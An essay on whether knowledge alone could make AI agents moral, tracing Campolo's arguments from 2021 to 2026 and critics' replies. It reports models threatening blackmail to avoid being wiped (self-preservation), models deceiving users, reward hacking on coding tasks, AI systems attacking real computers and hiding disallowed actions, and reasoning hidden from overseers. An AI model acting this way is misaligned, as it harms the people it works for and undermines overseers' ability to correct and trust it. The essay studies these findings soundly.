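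This answer prompted the objection that Campolo was assuming the AI would be a realist. The imagined AI does move quickly from learning which beings are conscious to judging that their experiences are valuable, though nothing it knows about the world forces it to make that judgement. It then decides just as quickly to act on it. However, the objection shows only that an AI might not reason this way, which is compatible with Campolo's claim that it might. Neither side gave a reason to think that one outcome was more likely.

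### Which goals are likely

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson finds it odd that an AI whose goal is to make paperclips could master moral philosophy to deceive humans, yet never use it to question that goal. He acknowledges that this is possible but denies that it's "trivial."

A commenter on an EA Forum essay that quotes Aaronson gave a reason to expect less from intelligence. The commenter compared the space of possible beliefs to a spider web with many centres, each a coherent set of beliefs. Reasoning moves a thinker towards a nearby centre, but nothing distinguishes the centre that contains the moral truth, so where the thinker ends up depends on where it starts. The essay's author disagreed, and thought reasoning can also reveal deep truths that were not implicit in a person's earlier beliefs. If the commenter is right, a goal-revising agent that starts with only an interest in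 knowledge could become perfectly coherent without ever caring about anyone's pain.

In a 2026 debate on LessWrong, an essayist conceded that very strange minds are possible, but argued that some goals have a "systematic Darwinian advantage" among agents that improve themselves and compete. These goals lead an agent to become more intelligent, keep its options open and expand its model of the world. Critics replied that the argument does not contradict even the strong orthogonality thesis, which concerns how hard it would be for someone who deeply understood intelligence to design a mind with a given goal. One critic said it was trivially false that competition makes every goal equally likely.

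The critics are right about what the thesis says, but many people seem to take it as a broader claim. In a small poll one participant had run, 14 of 16 respondents said the thesis implies that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one.

The essayist thought the strongest objection was that a single agent might take control of everything and then face no competition. The essayist replied that such an agent would still have to deal with errors, expansion and unfamiliar physics, and would stagnate and break up if it stopped getting smarter.

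If the essayist is right, competition would favour the goal-revising agent's initial drive for knowledge. That does not help Campolo much, because the essayist expected minds to converge on increasing their own intelligence, not on human morality. An agent that gave up useful experiments to spare mice might even lose to one that kept running them.

### Models that know better

Current language models offer some evidence about how well AIs act on what they know about morality. In *Dialogue*, the AI safety researcher known as davidad argues that the best models have grasped a natural abstraction of good, roughly a concept that very different minds would arrive at because it fits how the world is organised. He thinks this happened somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. But he concedes that the models do not reliably act on the concept and often try to deceive their users. He compares them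 to a student who understands calculus but still makes mistakes in an exam, and he partly blames training on coding tasks, which rewarded cheating.

The other speaker denies that humans or AIs have discovered any such concept. If morality were like calculating integrals, they would expect an agreed definition and whole classes of solved problems. Davidad answers that people could work out the area of a circle many centuries before anyone formally defined an integral. His confidence comes largely from long conversations with language models. The other speaker considers these a poor source because they also change how a person thinks. Both agree that the models deceive people. If davidad is right that the models understand what is good, they are examples of agents that know what is good but don't reliably act on it, because their training also rewarded something else.

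Anthropic's research on its own models shows a similar gap between having a moral concept and acting on it. In one fictional test, a company is about to wipe an AI that has read emails showing that the employee in charge is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair. In one example, the model noted that this "could be considered blackmail" but made the threat anyway because it decided that staying in operation mattered more.

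In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of closing this gap. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in fictional scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The amounts of training text are given in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
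| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples with more reasoning about ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of examples with ethical reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% or less |

The last row is the most encouraging for Campolo because it suggests that reasoning about what other people should do can affect a model's own conduct. In these examples a human faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, yet the training changed what the model did when it faced one itself. The advice-trained model also did best on a broader set of automated checks, so the training probably did more than teach it to pass one test.

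However, people supplied the values. To make the training examples, Claude drafted advice and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, the model misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly less than with no extra training. This method loads values by teaching reasons, and it would presumably work for other values too. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they should behave and then gave them identical alignment training. The models could adopt different values depending on which behavioural guidelines the documents discussed.

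Models that learned about a set of values also did not always adopt them. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution, and the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe. The researchers warn that they ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's small and mid-sized models, and that their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

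Later evidence is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the advice training having been the best of several methods on a few tests, but it makes it risky to assume that a model that acts on good reasons in those tests will do so everywhere.

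Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. This is a problem for Campolo's hope that people could judge the goal-revising agent by its actions, without reading its beliefs. An agent that had learned what people consider good could behave well while they were watching, and engineers would again have to search its parameters to find out why it behaved that way.

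## Why would knowledge change what an agent wants?

Campolo's 2021 post gave the goal-revising agent no definite rule for turning what it knows into what it wants. Campolo tried to narrow the problem later that year, on 21 November, in *From language to ethics by automated reasoning*. People may act ethically because they have felt pain, feel empathy, face social expectations, or have reasoned about what is right. Campolo conjectured that an AI that knew enough about the world in ordinary language could become aligned by reasoning alone, without feelings or social drives.

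To test this, engineers would build an AI that decides what to do by asking itself whether anything is valuable. If a variety of such AIs concluded that reducing suffering is better than maximising it, the conjecture would probably be correct. If they concluded that nothing matters, Campolo was prepared to accept that morality is subjective and human-centred. But this design already connects the AI's actions to its answer, so the test could show what such a mind concludes, but not why any mind would come to work this way.

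### The free agent

Campolo's *Free agents*, published in December 2023, describes such a mind in more detail. A free agent learns a model of the world and has an evaluation that scores possible states of the world. It also learns to reason by trying out "mental actions" in a private workspace and seeing what they do, much as a child learns to move its arms. "Free" refers to freedom of thought, and people could still restrict a free agent to answering yes or no.

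Campolo's toy model is a network in which each point stands for a state of the world and each arrow for an action that leads from one state to another. Every point has a number, and the agent tends to move towards higher numbers. The designer chooses the initial numbers, but from time to time the agent stops to reason and may change them, depending on the old numbers, what it knows and how it reasons.

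Suppose a cleaning robot can go to its charging dock, which it values at 5, or free a bird trapped in the chimney, which it values at 0. It goes to the dock. If it later reasons about the bird and raises the value of freeing it to 8, it will free the bird. Campolo's toy model allows this change, but it also allows the robot to think about the bird for an hour and leave the value at 0. In a note added in 2025, Campolo was "a bit unsatisfied" with the model because it describes a free agent from the outside and leaves many details open.

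Campolo expects the number to rise, again by analogy with people growing up. Once people realise they could pursue other goals, they ask whether any goal is more important than the others, and many conclude that conscious experience has value. Campolo expects some artificial agents to do the same if reasoning is useful in their environment. In a very simple environment, an agent might never learn to reason and would then keep the designer's numbers permanently.

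One commenter saw little difference between a free agent and a machine that maximises a fixed score, and thought *Free agents* only replaces the problem of finding a safe score with the problem of finding a safe way to learn one. Campolo agreed that a single fixed score could describe both machines in theory, but thought it more useful to think of scores that change. For example, a person could ask a language model what training objective would produce a more ethical model, and then train a new model on the answer. Here the model's own reasoning helps to change the objective. But the person supplied the wish for a more ethical model, and an explanation of moral motivation has to account for that wish.

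### Does the starting evaluation decide the outcome?

Another commenter called the starting evaluation "extremely central" and suspected that Campolo neglected it because all free agents were supposed to reach roughly the same conclusions, which the commenter doubted. Any two humans share a lot that an AI might not, so agreement among humans is a poor guide to what an AI would conclude. Campolo expected some convergence but did not know how much or from which starting points, and planned to care less about the starting evaluation if experiments showed more convergence.

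A reader on the EA Forum similarly worried that one mistake in the starting values could distort all the reasoning built on them. Campolo replied with the example of people who care about wild snakes and insects. But these people all started with roughly the same human way of evaluating things, which includes pain and pity as well as disgust. Finding out how much the starting values matter would require comparing minds that started with different ones.

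Campolo also imagines a robot with a brain very similar to a human's. It feels pain and empathy, and it has been to school. Nobody would expect it to care only about cuddling elephants, and an engineer would have to override most of its brain to make it do so. The example is a fair objection to the idea that designers can attach any goal to any mind without changing how the mind works. But the robot's designer gave it human feelings, which are a large part of the human starting evaluation.

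In a comment, Campolo seems happy to build an AI with many human biases and guide it by design towards working out ethics for itself, as one way to get a moral agent. That may well be practical, but it would be partly value loading.

An agent that started out bad would make a much better test. In 2026 Campolo considered an agent that engineers had trained both to say offensive things and to solve many kinds of complex problem. When asked what matters, it might use its problem-solving skills to reach the correct conclusion and propose a change to itself, and after enough such changes it could become moral. If this happened, its starting evaluation could hardly explain the result. Campolo offered this only as a possibility, and thought it would do little to stop criminals, who would keep using the immoral AI they already had.

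### From reward to moral action

In August 2025 Campolo made the much bolder claim that, for any conscious agent, there is some knowledge that would make it act morally. A conscious agent in this argument has experiences with valence, which feel good or bad, and can tell what it does from what happens to it. In 2021 Campolo had conjectured that an AI could become moral without feelings. The new argument starts from feelings, although Campolo suspects that it also applies to some AIs that are not conscious.

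Campolo's standard for acting morally is undemanding. The agent must be fairly impartial in considering others' experiences, and must avoid anything that almost everyone would recognise as very bad. It must also do this because of its own view of what matters. A four-year-old who behaves well only because she can't bear to upset her strict parents does not qualify, and neither does a robot that acts at random and happens to do good.

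The argument begins with an agent that repeats whatever feels good. Accurate beliefs usually help it get more reward, so it gradually learns which ways of forming beliefs are reliable and learns to act on the beliefs they produce. Campolo's example is a caveman who throws two stones against a wall to see which is tougher. If he then makes his tool from the tougher stone, he is acting rationally in Campolo's sense, because he has reliably learned that one action is better than another and takes the better one.

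Next, the agent learns about feelings. It knows from experience that intense suffering seizes its attention and seems worth preventing, and it learns that other beings can suffer too. Campolo thinks this knowledge will guide its actions even when the suffering would be someone else's.

Campolo asks readers to imagine learning that they will soon suffer terribly unless they push a button. The suffering would have no benefits, and they can decide calmly. Most people would push. In a second case, the button would spare a stranger from suffering instead. The reader will feel no guilt for refusing, no distress out of empathy and no pleasure from the stranger's pain. Campolo hopes the reader pushes again, and argues that the same kind of reasoning produced both decisions, since the reader felt no suffering in either case. Campolo accepts that this proves nothing, but thinks it suggests that a rational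 machine could reason the same way.

The two decisions could still differ, because a completely selfish person would push the first button after calm reasoning but could reason just as calmly about the stranger and walk away. Knowing that the stranger's pain would feel like their own does not make them want to prevent it. The thought experiment removes the feelings a reader would have at the time, but it cannot remove the concern for others that the reader has built up over a lifetime. Pushing the button also requires no sacrifice, so even someone who cares very little about strangers would do it. If it meant losing a finger, the reader might decide differently in the two cases.

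Much of the difficulty comes from two senses of the word "better". The caveman's stone is better for making the tool he wants, and he learns to act on such judgements because doing so brings him reward. Saving the stranger is supposed to be better regardless of what the agent wants, and Campolo stipulates that it brings no reward. The agent might extend its habit of acting on the first kind of judgement to the second. But it could also learn to tell them apart, as people do when they admit that giving away more money would be better and then keep it.

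Campolo sums up the argument by saying that nobody who knew everything about valence could think a world of happy people worse than one where everyone is always depressed. Many antirealists would agree, at least about human beings. But an agent could rank the two worlds correctly and still do nothing to bring about the better one.

### A wager against nihilism

A rational agent might conclude that nothing matters. Campolo responds with an argument similar to one by the philosopher Michael Huemer. If this nihilism is true, the agent loses nothing by acting morally, since no action is better than any other. If it is false, the agent's choices may matter a great deal. An agent that admits it could be wrong about nihilism should therefore act as though nihilism were false.

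Suppose the agent gives nihilism a probability of 0.95 and the moral view, on which suffering matters, a probability of 0.05. On the moral view, saving the stranger is worth 100. The expected value of saving the stranger is

0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 100 = 5,

and the expected value of doing nothing is 0. The agent should save the stranger even though it is nearly certain that nothing matters.

This works only while nihilism is the sole alternative. Suppose the agent also gives a probability of 0.05 to a view on which suffering is good, so that saving the stranger is worth −100, and lowers the probability of nihilism to 0.90. The expected value is now

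0.90 × 0 + 0.05 × 100 + 0.05 × (−100) = 0,

and the agent has no reason to do anything.

Campolo would deny that the two views deserve equal weight. Most moral and religious traditions treat some experiences as good or bad, and if something else were important, Campolo would expect to find convincing arguments for it in philosophy. If the view that suffering is good has a probability of only 0.01, the expected value recovers to 5 − 1 = 4. But the wager then depends on judging that suffering is more likely to be bad than good. An evolutionary debunker will say that humans agree about this because they evolved to hate pain, so their agreement should not sway an artificial mind.

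The size of the stakes also matters. If the unlikely view makes saving the stranger worth −1,000, a probability of 0.01 is enough to bring the total to 5 − 10 = −5. Campolo allows that very knowledgeable beings might discover forms of consciousness that matter more than any suffering or happiness humans know, though they would still think suffering matters. A remote possibility of this kind could lead an agent that follows the wager to neglect ordinary suffering.

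Even a wager with the right probabilities influences only an agent that already cares about what might matter. A machine that wants paperclips could agree that there is a 0.05 chance that suffering is bad and still choose whatever makes the most paperclips. The wager's payoff is moral value, which this machine is not trying to obtain. Yudkowsky's 1997 argument for building a superintelligence had the same form as this wager, and he later concluded that he had wrongly assumed "should" would compel any mind.

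Campolo uses the wager again for agents whose built-in biases give them values that would still conflict however much they knew. Campolo argues that an agent that understood its biases could swap them for another agent's, so it would need a reason to keep its own. If it thinks they are better, it has admitted that values can be compared. If it thinks no biases are better than others, the mere possibility that it is wrong should lead it to choose moral ones. But an agent can keep its values without believing that they are better by some neutral standard. As Bostrom argued, it will usually keep them because changing them would work against its current goals.

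### Psychopaths and a conscious paperclip maximiser

Psychopaths did not threaten Campolo's 2021 position, which required only that one suitable agent be possible. Campolo said then that the evidence about psychopaths was hard to interpret. Campolo's 2025 claim covers every conscious agent, so a single psychopath who knew enough and still didn't care would refute it.

Campolo replies that no psychopath knows nearly enough. Campolo asks whether the most immoral person imaginable would behave the same after spending a week going through the worst experiences any human has ever had, and whether that person, after living for a week as someone without antisocial tendencies, would take a pill to stay that way. Campolo also cites Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, who argues that there is too little evidence to call psychopaths untreatable. If therapy helps by making them more aware of the harm they do, some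 kinds of knowledge may improve their behaviour.

The commenter who stressed the starting evaluation half remembered stories that suggested the opposite. In them, people tried to teach sociopaths to care about others, and the sociopaths used what they learned to manipulate people more effectively. Neither side has strong evidence. But a week of agony would be a poor test of whether knowledge changes what someone wants, because it could change their character in many other ways. They might become gentler because of trauma, whereas Campolo's definition requires the change to come from their understanding of what matters.

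A conscious paperclip maximiser raises the problem without the complications of human psychology. Campolo calls it Clipponscious and thinks it must lack some knowledge. It may know too little about valence and other minds, not realise it could be wrong about paperclips, or not know how to change its future behaviour. Campolo thinks that once it had learned all this, it would eventually stop maximising paperclips, even if it still really liked them.

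This list leaves out the possibility that Clipponscious knows all of these things and doesn't care. It could understand exactly how awful suffering is, see how to rewrite its goals, and decide not to because that would mean fewer paperclips. To exclude this possibility, Campolo needs the step from the caveman's "better" to the moral "better". Without that step, whenever a critic produces a knowledgeable but immoral agent, a defender can reply that the agent lacks some further knowledge, which makes the claim very hard to refute.

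Campolo accepts that the claim might be false and offers a weaker one. Perhaps only some conscious agents act morally once they know enough, including at least some humans who do good because they think it matters. Engineers could then try to build an AI that resembles these people in the relevant ways and give it knowledge. Campolo cannot yet say what those ways are, and hopes that critics who find exceptions to the stronger claim will help identify them. In worse cases, knowledge might never be enough without something like empathy, or every conscious AI might decide to look after itself.

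### From wantons to moral agents

In *From wantons to moral agents* (2026), Campolo tries to describe how reasoning could come to control an agent's behaviour. Harry Frankfurt used the word "wanton" in 1971 for a being that acts on its desires but has no preference about which of them it acts on. He counted young children and all non-human animals with desires as wantons. An adult who wants a cigarette but wishes not to act on that desire is not a wanton, even if they give in.

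Campolo treats each influence on a wanton as a force that pushes for the available actions with different strengths. The forces add up, and the wanton takes the action with the highest total. One force comes from what seems worthwhile to the wanton, which its reasoning affects.

Suppose a hungry child can eat a whole loaf of bread or share it with a friend. Hunger pushes with strength 3 for eating it all and 1 for sharing, since the child would still get half. Habit adds 1 for eating it all. What seems worth doing adds 4 for sharing. As lists of two numbers, the forces are

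(3, 1) + (1, 0) + (0, 4) = (4, 5),

so the child shares. Taking away one force at a time shows which of them made the difference.

| Forces acting on the child | Eat it all | Share | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 4 | 5 | Share |
| Without hunger | 1 | 4 | Share |
| Without habit | 3 | 5 | Share |
| Without what seems worth doing | 4 | 1 | Eat it all |

Only removing the last force reverses the choice. If general reasoning produced that force, Campolo would say that the child was moved mainly by general reasoning in this case.

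A wanton that can reason about abstract subjects will eventually reason about itself. It will notice that several forces move it, that one of them depends on its own thinking, and that different thinking would have led to different actions. It may then ask whether acting on what seems worth doing is itself worth doing. Campolo expects it to answer using habits it learned from other problems, such as noticing uncertainty and thinking longer when that helps. It will probably conclude that it should be guided by a reliable way of working out what is worth doing, rather than by instinct or careless reasoning. It then has a preference about what moves it, so it is no longer a wanton.

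This account explains more clearly than the earlier posts why knowledge would change what an agent does. Knowledge changes the agent's view of what is worth doing, and the agent is built so that this view influences its actions. Campolo only has to show that some minds work this way, not that moral facts would move every possible mind.

But a mind with this force could direct it toward almost any conclusion. If careful reflection made eating the whole loaf seem most worth doing, the last force might be (4, 0), and the child would eat it all and approve of having done so. To get from a reflective agent to a moral one, Campolo assumes that agents of this kind, after enough learning and reasoning, agree that reducing suffering and promoting wellbeing are among the things most worth doing. Campolo acknowledges that this is an assumption and does not prove it, relying on the earlier arguments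 and the tests of language models to make it plausible.

Campolo thinks the account need only be roughly right to be useful, because designers could correct an agent whose reasoning went off course, for instance by directing its attention to questions it would otherwise drop. Training on human data would also give the agent human biases, which would make it more likely to conclude that suffering is bad. These measures would help make an AI well behaved, but they wouldn't help show whether it had discovered that suffering matters.
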